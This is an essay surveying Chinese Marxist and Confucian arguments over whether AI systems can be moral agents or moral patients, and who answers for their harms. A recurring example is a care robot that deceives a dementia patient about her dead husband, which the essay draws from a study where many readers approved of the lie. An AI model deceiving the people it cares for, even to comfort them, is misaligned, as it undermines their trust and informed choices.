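# Confucian and Marxist Views in Chinese Scholarship on Whether Machines Can Be Moral Agents

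## The question and the ideas it depends on

Since about 2017, philosophers writing in Chinese have argued over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. They also disagree about whether such a system deserves moral concern and how people should relate to it. Most of the arguments draw on Marxism or Confucianism. Marxist authors mostly reason from human labour and social relations. Confucian authors reason from moral feeling, from roles and rites, or from the kinship of all things, and reach opposing conclusions. The dispute matters in practice because engineers have to decide whose values a machine should follow when it serves people of different cultures.

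### A robot that lies to its patient

Suppose a robot looks after a woman with Alzheimer's disease who has forgotten that her husband is dead, and the robot tells her he will be home soon. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) used this story in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, an online study in which 498 people each read one of three stories about a deceiving robot. Those who read this one generally approved of what the robot did. According to a summary by QUT, an Australian university, 58% of respondents thought such a lie was justified if it spares someone's feelings or prevents harm.

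Whether the lie was acceptable is a separate question from whether the robot is a moral agent. If the robot is a moral agent, it lied, and people can blame or praise it. If it is not, the lie is more like a recorded message, which a person, not the robot, may well have used to deceive.

A separate question is whether the robot is a moral patient, a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, so a machine might also be one without the other. Dai Yibin took roughly this view in 2020, according to *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (Hou Naizhen 侯, 2022), a Japanese-language survey of AI ethics research in China. Dai denies that robots can be moral agents, since they cannot have mental states. But he adapts the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea of the "face of the other" and suggests that a robot could count as a "quasi-other", which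 depends on us, whereas the self depends on a human other. For this, either the robot must have learned language and engage actively with people, as a care robot does when it nurses an old person, or somebody must have formed a meaningful relationship with it. The robot in the story would probably qualify.

Another question is who answers for the lie. According to Hou, Duan Weiwen argued in 2017 that today's AI only imitates the functions of a subject and has no will or self-consciousness. Duan replaces the picture of a human facing a machine with a model of three parties: the people who control the system, the AI together with its designers, and the ordinary user. He wants to separate responsibility for control from responsibility for design. In a care home, the manager who switched on the comforting script would answer for that decision, and the manufacturer would answer for building a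 machine that could deliver it. Ordinary people sometimes seem to reason similarly. When Rosero and colleagues told participants about a housekeeping robot that secretly filmed a visitor, many of them implicated someone other than the robot.

### "Agent" and "subject" in Chinese

The term "moral agent" is not quite neutral, even in English. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Agent*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, defines it as a *person* who can tell right from wrong and answer for their actions, which rules out machines by definition. The difficulty is greater in Chinese because authors translate the term in two ways. Hou gives both *daode xingweizhe* ("moral actor") and *daode zhuti* ("moral subject").

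Philosophers use *zhuti* for the subject, the one who knows and acts, as opposed to the object, the thing known or acted on. The word suggests selfhood. Wei (2024), in *Agency and Intentionality for Artificial Agents*, distinguishes subjects from agents. An agent is anything that acts, including robots, animals and even reactive agents in chemistry, and it may be unconscious. A subject must be conscious and know who it is, and in philosophy the word refers to a human being. Wei grants that artificial agents have goals and direct themselves toward things, but calls this an "as if" intention. We can begin to investigate whether a robot is a moral *actor* by watching what it does, but it cannot be a moral *subject* in Wei's sense, because subjects are human by definition.

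But using the word need not lead to that result. In *反思機器人的道德擬人主義* ("Reflection on the Moral Anthropomorphism of Robots"), Ho Tsung-Hsing (何, 2020), a philosopher in Taiwan, uses a purely behavioural test for *daode zhuti*, under which a robot counts as a moral subject if it does what people judge right and avoids what they judge wrong, whatever goes on inside it. Ho's reason is practical. People want to know when a robot can safely work without supervision, and its conduct is what matters for that purpose.

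Ho's standard for a *daode zhuti* is easy for robots to meet, but he denies them some of the permissions that humans have. He imagines a man sobbing in a park who tells a passer-by to go away. A human stranger may stay and try again to comfort him, because her persistence expresses real goodwill and people expect some goodwill of one another. A robot may contact his family or the police, but it should not persist, because it has no goodwill to express. A care robot is a partial exception, because whoever buys one may have tacitly accepted its interference in matters of care. So Ho and Wei could agree on nearly every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether it is a *daode zhuti*.

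English abstracts do not make any of this clear. *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject*, a Marxist paper, translates *daode zhuti* as "moral subject" in one sentence and "moral agent" in another. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *Analysis of the Status of Moral Agent of Artificial Intelligence*, use "moral agent" for the same Chinese phrase. They deny AI that status because, they argue, a moral subject needs kinds of language, thought and culture that only humans have. An English reader could easily think they are denying AI a much less demanding status.

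Engineers and officials mostly avoid the problem. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), a guide to Chinese technology vocabulary, identifies two families of terms for AI agents in the technical sense: *daili*, a proxy acting for someone else, and *zhinengti*, an "intelligent entity". Neither term implies a self. Some philosophers have begun to write *daode zhinengti*, "moral intelligent entity", which may in time weaken the link between moral agency and selfhood. Others look for a middle term. Luo and Li's *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as having developed from an instrument into a "collaborative subject" and finally into a quasi-subject, which behaves in some ways like a subject without being one in the full sense.

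### The Marxist vocabulary

Marxist authors rely on four terms that they use in a different sense from ordinary English. *Practice* (*shijian*) is purposeful social activity, above all productive labour, by which people change the world and themselves. For example, villagers who cut terraces into a hillside to grow rice change the hill, and in doing so learn to plan ahead, share water and settle quarrels over it.

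*Objectification* here means embodying human abilities and aims in a made thing, not treating people as objects. A finished jug, for example, still embodies the potter's skill.

*Alienation* is the condition in which people's own products or powers come to control them like an outside force. For example, when an employer uses a warehouse packer's best week to set a quota she can no longer meet, her own effort becomes a source of pressure on her.

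A *mode of production* is the way a society organises labour and the ownership of its tools. A weaver who owns her loom sells cloth. If a mill owner owns the same loom and employs her to work it, she sells her working hours instead, even though the machine and her hand movements are the same.

*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* places an AI system in the same position as the jug. The system embodies human knowledge but takes no part in the practice through which, on this view, people acquire purposes and responsibility. The paper also predicts a new form of alienation if people hand their moral judgement over to AI.

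### The Confucian vocabulary

*Ren*, or humaneness, is the central Confucian virtue of care for others. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) explains that the written character combines "person" and "two". In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his disciples, *ren* is rooted in respect for parents and elder brothers. In the classic illustration, from the later Confucian Mencius, anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and pity, and moves to help.

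*Li*, usually translated "rites", means the shared forms of conduct, ceremonial or not, that express respect and fit a person's roles. One example is a host standing up to greet an elderly guest.

*Zhong* means doing one's part faithfully, as when an interpreter translates a rude remark accurately although she would rather soften it. *Shu* means not doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. A man who hated being teased in his first job practices it when he does not tease the new recruit.

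These ideas do not settle how to judge the lying robot. *Ren* might favour comforting the patient. Applying *shu* means asking whether one would want to spend one's own last years among such lies, and people differ on that. What *zhong* requires depends on what a nurse's role includes. Chinese authors have discussed very similar cases. *AI阿铁可以行孝吗* ("Can the AI A-Tie Practise Filial Piety?") weighs robot nursing against the Confucian duty of children to care for their parents, and concludes that a care robot is more than a tool for delivering a service because it changes the relationships around it.

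### Alignment and its targets

Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour accord with chosen human aims or values. The alignment target is what designers align the system with. The care robot could follow the instructions of the patient's daughter, who has asked it never to mention the death, or the patient's own preferences, if these can still be known. Designers could instead give it the role duties of a nurse, a list of values that includes honesty, or the law on informed consent. A robot that fully met one of these targets might still do what another forbids, so technical success doesn't settle which target to choose.

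Whether machines can be moral agents affects that choice. If they cannot, humans have to pick the target and answer for the result, but if they can, it is harder to explain why only the machines should adapt. Some authors therefore propose replacing one-way alignment with *value symbiosis*, in which humans and autonomous machines benefit and recognise each other.

### Where the debate takes place

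Three academic communities carry on the discussion, with some movement between them. The first is the schools of Marxism at Chinese universities, where Zhang and Dong work. The second is specialists in Chinese philosophy. In the winter of 2018 the Confucius Academy (Kongxuetang) held a debate on whether the old Confucian distinction between humans and beasts works for robots, and several speakers published their contributions the following year. The third is the philosophy of technology, which in China grew out of the "dialectics of nature", a field named after Friedrich Engels's unfinished manuscript on the natural sciences.

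Liu Baojie (2026), in *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, divides the history of the field in China into five stages. From 1956 to 1976 it was not yet a separate subject. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied the dialectics of nature, the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen and the philosopher Chen Changshu wrote about engineering method, and a 1960 article on the internal contradictions of machine tools caught Mao Zedong's interest. Between 1976 and 1985 scholars translated foreign work and outlined a discipline under Marxist guidance. The third stage began with a first national conference in Chengdu in 1985 and lasted until 2001. It produced a professional society, a "Northeastern school" based at three technical universities, and, in 1999, Chen's systematic treatise. From 2001 to 2015 the field absorbed the work of European and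 American authors and turned toward ethics. Since 2015 its members have tried to build a philosophy of technology with Chinese characteristics. Liu Baojie lists artificial moral agents and value alignment among their current topics, and sees a marked return to Marx's own writings on machinery. He teaches in a school of Marxism and recommends that return himself. Confucian thought has almost no place in his history, which may help explain why the Confucian and Marxist literatures so often don't engage with each other.

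Chinese papers on AI ethics multiplied from the second half of 2017, after the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan that July. Hou counts about fifteen uses of the word "ethics" in the plan and notes that the council made ethical norms a "safeguard measure" for its AI strategy. Di Toro identifies it as the first document of the People's Republic to discuss AI ethics. Du Yanyong had already proposed in 2016 that designers limit both the intelligence of AI products and the range of their uses. The government wanted AI that was safe, reliable and controllable, and it did not need a theory of moral agency for that. Philosophers raised the question of what sort of being was under control. Di Toro found 151 articles on AI ethics in China's main academic database for the first half of 2025 alone.

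### Limits of the evidence

Much of this work reaches readers outside China only through abstracts and surveys. An abstract gives a conclusion and perhaps its main premise, but rarely the replies to objections, so a position can look cruder than it is. Hou's survey is the most useful guide to the early years, but it covers only July 2017 to January 2021. Hou presents it as a selection of notable work rather than a comprehensive or statistical study.

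Some central "Confucian" texts were also first written in English. JeeLoo Liu's "Confucian Robotic Ethics", which turns *zhong*, *shu* and *ren* into rules for robots, was an English paper for a 2017 conference in Hong Kong. A Chinese translation followed in 2018, and in 2020 two scholars in China, Wu Tongli and Fang Xudong, published criticisms of the paper, arguing in part that it misreads Confucian ethics.

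That quarrel shows why none of these authors should be treated as the voice of a culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* points out that canonical Chinese texts invite several interpretations, partly because they stay close to everyday moral experience and leave much of the theory to the reader. Some of these authors also draw on Western philosophers. Dai builds on Levinas, and Ho's argument about the man in the park comes from P. F. Strawson. Among those who do argue from Confucian sources, Fu Changzhen holds that robots lack the natural feeling that makes humans responsible, while Peng Guoxiang thinks that an AI with consciousness and emotions could become a friend.

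## The Marxist argument that machines cannot be moral agents

Most Marxist authors who deny that machines can be moral agents argue that people became able to act rightly or wrongly through practice, and that machines do not take part in practice. The argument draws on Marx and Engels, who compared human labour with the activity of animals. Chinese authors now apply that comparison to AI.

### Human labour in Marx and Engels

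The best-known comparison comes from Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867). Marx writes that a bee builds cells that would put many architects to shame, but even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect imagines the building before putting it up. The builder must then follow this plan and keep her will and attention on it throughout, and this takes more effort the less she enjoys the job.

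In the same chapter, Marx writes that people change their own nature by changing the world. Machines, by contrast, are in his account tools that workers use to act on material, and they rust or rot unless living labour uses them.

Marx had already tried to explain what the bee lacks in his *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. He writes that an animal is "immediately one with its life activity", whereas people can make their own activity an object of will and thought. An engineer, unlike a beaver, can ask whether a valley needs a dam, or give up engineering. Marx grants that animals produce things, but says they make only what they or their young immediately need. People, he says, also produce when no physical need drives them, and can work to the standard of any species or for the sake of beauty. He calls the human being a "species-being", roughly one that can reflect on the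 life of its kind and treat that life as its own concern. The passage does not discuss blame, but it is relevant to it, since it would be strange to blame a creature that could not step back from what it was doing.

In the *Theses On Feuerbach*, notes written in the spring of 1845, Marx shifts attention from the individual to society. He argues in the sixth thesis that the human essence is "the ensemble of the social relations", rather than something abstract inside each person. A nurse, for example, is a nurse because of her relations to patients, colleagues and an employer, and nobody could discover this by examining her brain. In the third thesis, Marx argues that people change their circumstances and themselves in the same process.

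Engels added an account of human evolution in *The Part played by Labour in the Transition from Ape to Man*, an unfinished essay of 1876 in which he wrote that "labour created man himself". He argued that walking upright freed apes' hands, which became more skilful with use over a vast period. Working together gave these creatures something to say to one another, and labour and speech then drove the growth of the brain. Engels relied partly on the inheritance of acquired skills, which biologists have since rejected. Later Marxists took from the essay the idea that labour came first and helped to form the mind, rather than merely carrying out its plans.

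Engels distinguished humans from animals less sharply than many of his successors did. He accepted that animals can plan, and saw the beginnings of planned action in all living matter. But he thought no animal had ever mastered its environment and made it serve its ends.

### Yuan's argument from practice

Yuan Wei, who teaches in the School of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, gives the fullest version of the argument for AI. Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, starts from the fear that AI will one day dominate humanity. He thinks this fear rests on a hidden assumption, that AI is a kind of human being whose abilities exceed those of existing humans. His case against the assumption runs roughly as follows:

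1. Practice is the human way of existing and what fundamentally separates humans from all other things.
2. Practice requires a purpose, creativity and awareness of oneself and of what one is doing.
3. Practice is also a two-way process. People put their abilities and aims into a thing, guided by their own needs, and the thing in turn shapes them by adding to what they know.
4. AI has no purpose, because it only carries out instructions.
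5. AI has no creativity, because it cannot go beyond what its rules or algorithm allow.
6. AI has no awareness of what it is doing.
7. AI has no needs or ideals to put into things, and it does not learn from them.
8. AI therefore does not practise, and so it is not human.
9. AI is a product of human practice. It is objectified human power, an upgraded machine or "machine 2.0", and cannot surpass humans in every respect or rule them.

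Yuan argues that AI systems have no purposes of their own because of how they work. A rule-based program applies rules that people wrote. A neural network's algorithm fixes in advance how it learns and within what range, so Yuan counts its learning as another way of following instructions. By this reasoning, when the care robot tells a widow her husband will be home soon, the aim of comforting her belongs to whoever designed or chose the response, not to the robot.

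Yuan's examples of human creativity are trains, electric lights and computers, which people invented and nature would not have produced. His own history of AI includes an example that fits his argument less well. In 1955 and 1956 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and John Shaw developed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Yuan would presumably reply that finding a proof within fixed rules is not creation, but much of human mathematics consists of finding such proofs.

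Yuan uses the American philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" to argue that AI lacks awareness. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. His answers look like a native speaker's to people outside, but he doesn't understand them. Yuan thinks AI is in the same position. AlphaGo, for example, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without knowing that it was playing Go.

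The two-way process is the most distinctively Marxist part of the argument. A potter puts her skill into the clay and also learns from it how thin a wall can be before it collapses. Yuan says AI can do neither. It has no beliefs or ideals to embody in anything, and no needs, whether for food or for beauty. He ranks it below animals in this respect, since they have instincts to satisfy. He also says AI takes in nothing from the objects it handles, because a network trained for one kind of situation needs a new algorithm for another, and he quotes a remark that neural networks have not learned anything.

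Older machines mainly replaced physical labour, and AI, or "Machine 2.0", also replaces some mental labour. Yuan thinks both are still means that people use, and that their benefits and dangers depend on the mode of production.

Yuan's last step is weaker than the rest. Showing that AI is not human does not show that it is safe, since a virus is not human and has no purposes but can still overwhelm a society. Yuan also never says that only beings that practise can act rightly or wrongly. Without that premise, his conclusion about what AI is does not show whether it can be morally responsible.

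### From practice to responsibility

*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject*, published in 2026 in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, supplies the missing premise by tracing responsibility, and the ability to choose between values, to material production. This is plausible. In a fishing village that shares its nets, for example, people have to settle who mends them, who eats first after a bad week, and what to do about a man who keeps missing his turn. They develop ideas of fairness and blame in the process, and their children grow up with those ideas.

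According to the paper, AI stands outside the social relations of production and so cannot have moral feelings or responsibilities that developed historically. Companies own AI systems and use them in production every day, so the premise is false if taken literally. It makes more sense as a claim about AI's position in production. A warehouse system that assigns shifts is a tool its owner uses, not a party to any agreement. Nobody owes it wages, and it will not lose its home if the warehouse closes. The workers it schedules can owe things to one another and be let down, and much of ordinary responsibility consists of such ties.

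The paper's other premise is that algorithms and data determine what AI does, so it has no free purposes of its own. A Marxist has to handle this premise carefully, because Marx also thought that circumstances shape people, and he did not think anyone had a will independent of all causes. His third thesis on Feuerbach adds that people can change the circumstances that formed them. The relevant question about a machine would then be whether it can revise the aims its training gave it, and knowing that it runs on an algorithm is not enough to answer that.

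The paper also warns that if people treated AI as a moral subject anyway, their own moral judgement would wither and they would lose sight of who holds power. Suppose a bank's system turns down a family's mortgage application and the branch manager says that the AI decided. The family then blames the software and overlooks the directors who set the lending targets. The paper calls this the reification of responsibility, meaning that a relation between people comes to look like a property of a thing.

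This is a good reason to be careful about blaming machines, but it does not bear on whether a machine could deserve blame. A machine that met the conditions for moral agency would be a moral agent even if saying so had bad effects. Holding one party responsible also need not excuse another, just as a hospital can be liable for a negligent surgeon even though the surgeon is a moral agent.

### The humanist version

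Li, Bai and Xiong (2025), all at Fudan University's Institute of Marxist Studies in Shanghai, develop the worry about responsibility in more detail in *Ontology Analysis on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly oppose the proposal to make AI a legal person. They cite a death involving the da Vinci surgical robot, which an investigation attributed mainly to the surgeon's errors. In such cases, they say, operators blame the device and manufacturers look for technical exemptions, so the injured party may get nothing. Making the robot a legal person would give operators and manufacturers another way to avoid responsibility.

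In their view, punishing the robot would achieve little, because deleting a program neither makes it reflect on what it did nor consoles a bereaved family. They prefer to hold the people who build and use AI jointly responsible, or to impose strict liability, under which someone has to pay for harm even if nobody can prove fault. These proposals are sensible for present systems, and they do not depend on the Marxist theory of the subject.

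Li and colleagues criticize earlier opponents of AI personhood for relying on a crude opposition between subject and object, or for arguing in a circle. They look for a deeper foundation in the history of philosophy, from Protagoras, the ancient Greek who called man the measure of all things, to Kant and finally Marx. From Marx they take the statement that the subject is human and the object is nature. They conclude that a subject is a human being who consciously and purposefully comes to know the world or change it. In their view, groups can also be subjects, but only if they include people, which is why a company can be a legal person and a fully autonomous AI system cannot. They call this requirement the "bottom line" of humanism.

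A definition of this kind excludes machines whatever their abilities. The paper lists differences between people and generative AI. It describes the human self as having a body, reflecting on itself and developing, and AI as static and passive, able to respond to commands but not to start relationships. But it also says that a future AI with self-awareness would still be a tool, because people would have made it to serve them, and that it would have to obey the "three laws" of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. If self-awareness would make no difference, the lack of it cannot be the reason for excluding today's systems.

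It is also doubtful that a being's origin determines what it is. Some parents have a child mainly so that someone will take over the farm, but that doesn't make the child a tool. The paper bases its account of dignity on Kant, but the passage it quotes gives absolute worth to human beings *and all other rational beings*, which leaves room for rational beings that are not human. The paper could argue that no machine will ever be rational in Kant's sense, but its definition was supposed to make such an argument about machines unnecessary.

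### Definitions and claims of fact

Yuan's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because much of it concerns what AI can do. In his first three steps, he defines practice and treats it as what distinguishes humans. The next four are claims about what AI lacks, which could in principle be checked.

In places, though, Yuan makes these factual claims untestable. He counts everything a program does as carrying out instructions, even when nobody told it what to do in that case. Under this rule, no behaviour could show that a program has a purpose. A similar rule would imply that people have no purposes either, because their brain cells follow the laws of chemistry, but nobody concludes from this that the architect has no plan.

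The Chinese room has a related difficulty, because Searle set it up so that outward conduct could not reveal whether there is understanding inside. Philosophers still disagree about what it proves, and one familiar reply is that the whole system of man and rulebook might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Marxists have a further reason not to rely on it. In the second thesis on Feuerbach, Marx dismisses the dispute over whether thinking isolated from practice is real as "a purely scholastic question".

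Whether "AI does not practise" begs the question depends on what "practice" means. If it means human activity by definition, the sentence only repeats that AI is not human. Marx's famous passage on labour in *Capital* invites this reading, because he presupposes there a form of labour that is "exclusively human". The assumption does no harm in *Capital*, where Marx wanted to describe labour in general before turning to labour under capitalism, not to work out which beings are capable of it. An author who uses the passage to decide which beings can labour is taking the answer from Marx's assumption. Marx himself criticised this kind of mistake in 1844, when he accused the economists of his day of assuming what they were supposed to explain.

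If "practice" instead means any activity with the features Yuan lists, the argument is not circular, but it holds only as long as machines lack those features. Zhang Zhipeng, also at Fudan, accepts this consequence in *We Have Always Been Post-Human* (2023). Zhang starts from Marx's concept of "objective activity", the process in which both people and things take shape, and denies that an unbridgeable gap separates them. Humans are active and reflective in this process, and can change it and build new relations out of old ones. An object that could do all this in the same way as a human would count as human. Zhang judged that no machine could yet do so, and wanted to keep the distinction between people and things for the time being.

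Other Marxists think machines already meet some of the conditions for moral agency. Wu and Li (2025), in *From "Technological Empowerment" to "Human-Machine Integration"*, use Marx's theory of living labour to argue that large AI models show intentionality and autonomy. Cheng and Chen (2022), in *The Moral Practice of Artificial Intelligence Agents*, think machines have a moral practice of their own, which develops as they interact with people, social rules and other machines. Their later paper with Hu, *Distributed Moral Mechanism* (Cheng, Hu and Chen, 2024), objects that current ways of building ethics into AI cut it off from practice. Yuan could not accept this objection, because he thinks machines have no practice to begin with. Yet Cheng and Chen also belong to a school of Marxism, at Northeastern University in Shenyang, so even Marxist philosophers disagree about what "practice" means.

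Of Yuan's factual claims, those about creativity and learning look the most dated for the AI systems of 2026, and the one about needs looks the strongest. A care robot does not get hungry or lonely, and it seems nothing can go well or badly for it. This would explain why its goals are not its own in the way that a nurse's are. But the claim does not fit easily with the 1844 manuscripts, where Marx says that people truly produce only when they are free from physical need. Yuan can answer that only beings who can be hungry can be freed from hunger.

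It is less clear why an agent must have needs in order to act wrongly. A woman who no longer felt appetite or fear after an illness could still break a promise, and her friends could still blame her. A Marxist would probably reply that she learned what a promise is when she still needed other people. This reply is reasonable, but it makes her moral agency depend on her history rather than her present needs.

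### Infants and people who do not work

A newborn baby makes nothing, has no plans and does not understand what it is doing, so by Yuan's criteria it does not practise. If only beings that practise are human, the baby is not human. The same reasoning would exclude a person with late-stage dementia.

Denying that babies are moral agents would be acceptable, since nobody blames a baby for crying. Yang Tongjin (2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The Continuing Expansion of the Range of Moral Concern"), credits environmental ethics with separating moral patients from moral agents and so bringing animals and the rest of nature within moral concern. Using practice to decide who is human or who has dignity is a problem, because a baby should not have to earn humanity or dignity.

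Adults who do not work are a harder case, even for moral agency. A woman with a severe physical disability who has never had a job can still lie or keep a difficult promise. A man who lives on inherited rents can behave disgracefully. If moral agency came from each person's own productive labour, neither would be a moral agent.

Marxists can reply that practice is a feature of the human species, not a test that each individual must pass. *广义历史唯物主义视野中人的本质问题及其哲学意义* ("The Problem of the Human Essence in the View of Broad Historical Materialism and Its Philosophical Significance"), by the Peking University philosopher Yang Xuegong (2014), can be used to support this reply. Yang calls practice the primary essence of human beings and social relations a secondary essence that grows out of it. He reads the sixth thesis as advice on how to study people, not as a definition of a person. He also points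 out that "practice" in Marx means more than earning a living. It includes the free, conscious activity that Marx hoped would flourish once people had to spend less of their lives on necessary labour. Given that hope, Marx can hardly have believed that people become less human when they stop working.

This accounts for the two adults. The man with rental income eats food that other people grew, and he and the disabled woman learned to speak and to judge conduct from people whose lives depended on shared work. Yang notes that Marx regarded an individual's life as social even when the person does nothing jointly with others.

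The reply works less well for the baby. If the baby counts because it belongs to a species that engages in practice, then a machine is excluded because it does not belong to that species, whatever it can do. Li and colleagues accept something close to this. They hold that people have the moral and legal standing of a person from birth, and that no law grants it or can take it away. This protects every human being, including those who will never be able to act, but it gives no reason to think that being born human is what counts.

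A Marxist could say instead that babies gradually learn to take part in practice. Adults feed them, scold them and give them small jobs, and a six-year-old who has to share food is already learning about fairness. This explains how moral agency develops, but it does not cover people whose disabilities prevent that development. It also allows that machines might become moral agents, since a system that worked alongside people and was changed by that work might develop in a similar way.

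Engels thought that dogs and horses had acquired affection and gratitude, feelings "previously foreign to them", by living with people. If he was right, living among humans can give nonhuman creatures something like moral feeling, which makes it harder to rule out that machines could acquire it the same way. But dogs and horses could feel hunger and fear before anyone tamed them, so a Marxist can still hold that living among humans produces moral feeling only in beings that already have needs.

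## The Marxist dispute over alienation and ownership

If an AI system cannot do wrong, somebody else has to answer for the harm it causes. Many Marxist authors look past the individual user or engineer to the society that owns the machines, as Yuan does in tying AI's benefits and dangers to the mode of production. For example, workers who own a laundry together might use a scheduling program to shorten everyone's workday, while an owner who wants to cut costs might use the same program to lay off half the staff.

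Marxists who accept this still disagree about how much of the trouble comes from ownership and how much from the technology.

### Machinery in the *Grundrisse*

Marx discusses automatic machinery in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks from 1857 and 1858 that he never published. He writes that nature does not build locomotives, railways or telegraphs. They are "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", or knowledge that people have turned into objects. He uses the term "general intellect" for the accumulated knowledge that a society can use in production. Much of a hand-loom weaver's skill is in her hands and dies with her, whereas a power loom contains mechanics that scientists and engineers worked out over generations, and whoever can afford the loom can use that knowledge without understanding it.

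In *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系* ("Constructing a New Type of Human-Machine Relationship in the Intelligent Era"), Wang Yaqi (2026) explains Marx's criticism of machine systems under capitalism. A craftsman uses a tool, but in a machine system, where connected machines pass work from one to the next, the machines set the pace and the worker tends them. Capital owns the machines and so controls the knowledge in them, which is why workers experience science as a hostile power. In Wang Yaqi's reading, capital rules the worker through the machine, although the machine appears to rule. Marx adds that another system may suit machinery better than capitalism does, even if machinery is the form that suits capital best.

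Marx also makes a hopeful argument in the notebooks. As production comes to depend more on science and less on hours worked, labour time stops being a sensible measure of wealth, and free time can replace it. Everyone could then develop in the arts and sciences. Here Marx writes that the worker now stands beside the production process instead of being its main actor. Wang Yaqi cites the remark as evidence that workers lose their standing as subjects. Wang Shuixing (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”* ("Artificial Intelligence and the 'New Confirmation' of Marx's Human Essence"), takes it as a prediction about communism that unmanned factories are already making true. The hopeful reading fits the surrounding passage better, but Marx also expected capital to keep turning the saved time into extra work.

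### AI as a social brain

Liu Fangxi's *自动社会机械大脑* ("The Automatic Social Mechanical Brain", 2025) applies the *Grundrisse* to AI most directly. Liu argues that humans have had three tools for producing intelligence: the brain, writing and other symbols, and AI. The brain works by itself, but it is biological and belongs to one individual. Writing and other symbols store the knowledge of many people outside the body, but they cannot work by themselves. A mathematics book, for example, cannot solve equations. AI stores social knowledge outside the body and also works by itself.

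Liu Fangxi sees two revolutions. In the first, steam-driven machinery replaced the trade secrets in craftsmen's heads with natural science. In the second, computers are now taking over the skill of handling symbols. Wang Yaqi disagrees about the first revolution. She says that the machines Marx wrote about had almost nothing to do with mental work, and that nobody can simply infer the character of AI from them.

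Unlike Yuan, Liu Fangxi accepts that computers are intelligent, because they can turn a jumble of information into an ordered product. By that standard, even a program that alphabetizes a guest list is intelligent, but Liu Fangxi's conclusion that machine intelligence is real and still *human* does not depend on it. AI is neither individual nor biological, but it can still be human, because a society is human just as an individual is. ChatGPT, for instance, exists because its developers gathered an enormous amount of human writing. People don't mistake an encyclopaedia for an alien mind, and Liu Fangxi thinks they make this mistake about AI only because it works by itself.

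Private ownership makes the mistake more tempting. A clerk who loses her job to a program faces a power much greater than her own. If she thinks of that power as a new species, she will overlook the company that bought the program. Liu Fangxi says this confuses a "sociological problem" with an "ontological" one, because it blames the nature of the machine for something that social arrangements cause. The classic example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Liu's recent example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's forecast that a superior "Homo Deus" will replace humanity. On this view, we should expect conflict between classes of people, especially as office workers lose their jobs.

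The argument convincingly explains where much of AI's ability comes from, but it is less helpful for predicting what AI will do. A bureaucracy made up entirely of people can still carry on with a policy that none of them wants. Some AI abilities also depend little on the written record. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. Liu Fangxi could answer that people invented Go and wrote the program. By that standard, though, everything people build is human however it behaves, so calling AI human gives no reassurance about what it will do.

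### "New alienation" or "new confirmation"

Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, is the best-known defender of the view that AI brings a new kind of alienation. He made the case in Chinese in 2020, and an English version, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, followed in 2022. *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* ("The Capitalisation of Digital Technology and the New Alienation of Labour"), by Xiao Feng (2022), lists the four forms of alienation Marx described: workers become estranged from what they make, from the activity of making it, from their own human nature and from one another.

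All four concern people who have work. Sun worries about the "digital poor", who lose the chance to work and the worth it gave them. The economy shuts them out, and their lives come to seem empty and absurd. People with jobs are at risk too, becoming "vassals" and "slaves" of a system that runs at high speed as the whole society comes to depend on intelligent technology. Sun adds that robots blur the line between humans and machines, making it less clear what a human being is. He asks for new theories of alienation and a society in which humans and intelligent machines can develop together.

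Wang Shuixing, who teaches in the School of Marxism at Jiangxi Normal University, answers that AI is a "new confirmation" of the human essence. A bridge confirms its builders' powers, and AI does this on a larger scale. Marx described the human essence in terms of labour and social relations, and Wang Shuixing thinks AI enriches both. It can replace people's labour but not people themselves, and by taking over dull and heavy work it leaves them the work that needs imagination, feeling or intuition. It also connects them across distances, as smartphones already do.

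Wang Shuixing blames capital when AI harms people, and calls the new alienation an episode in a longer advance. Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. Wang adds that the "intelligent mill" will produce socialism and communism. In Wang's view, AI will end wage labour and the class that lives off it, but humanity will survive.

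The two positions are closer than they appear, because Sun also blames private ownership. In *论数字资本主义时代的消费异化* ("On the Alienation of Consumption in the Age of Digital Capitalism", 2022), he describes a "logic of capital" and a "logic of technology" that strengthen each other on the basis of private ownership, and he wants to end both. Wang Shuixing accepts that AI will not dissolve alienation by itself and that alienation will last throughout the transition to communism. Xiao Feng uses the phrase "new alienation" for things like the unpaid labour of people who use digital media, but traces it entirely to the capitalist use of technology.

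Sun and Wang Shuixing disagree about whether technology itself contributes to alienation, regardless of who owns it. In a hypothetical town, the residents jointly own the bus company and let an AI system plan the routes. The system works so well that after ten years nobody in town can draw up a timetable or explain why the Tuesday bus skips the hospital. No capitalist profits from this, yet the residents depend on something they made and no longer understand, which fits Sun's description well. Wang could call this bad management, but common ownership did not prevent it.

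Wang Shuixing's definition of the human essence also has a problem. Wang holds that this essence has no limit because technology has none, and that it develops however technology develops. If every technical advance counts as human growth by definition, no technology could be evidence against the theory.

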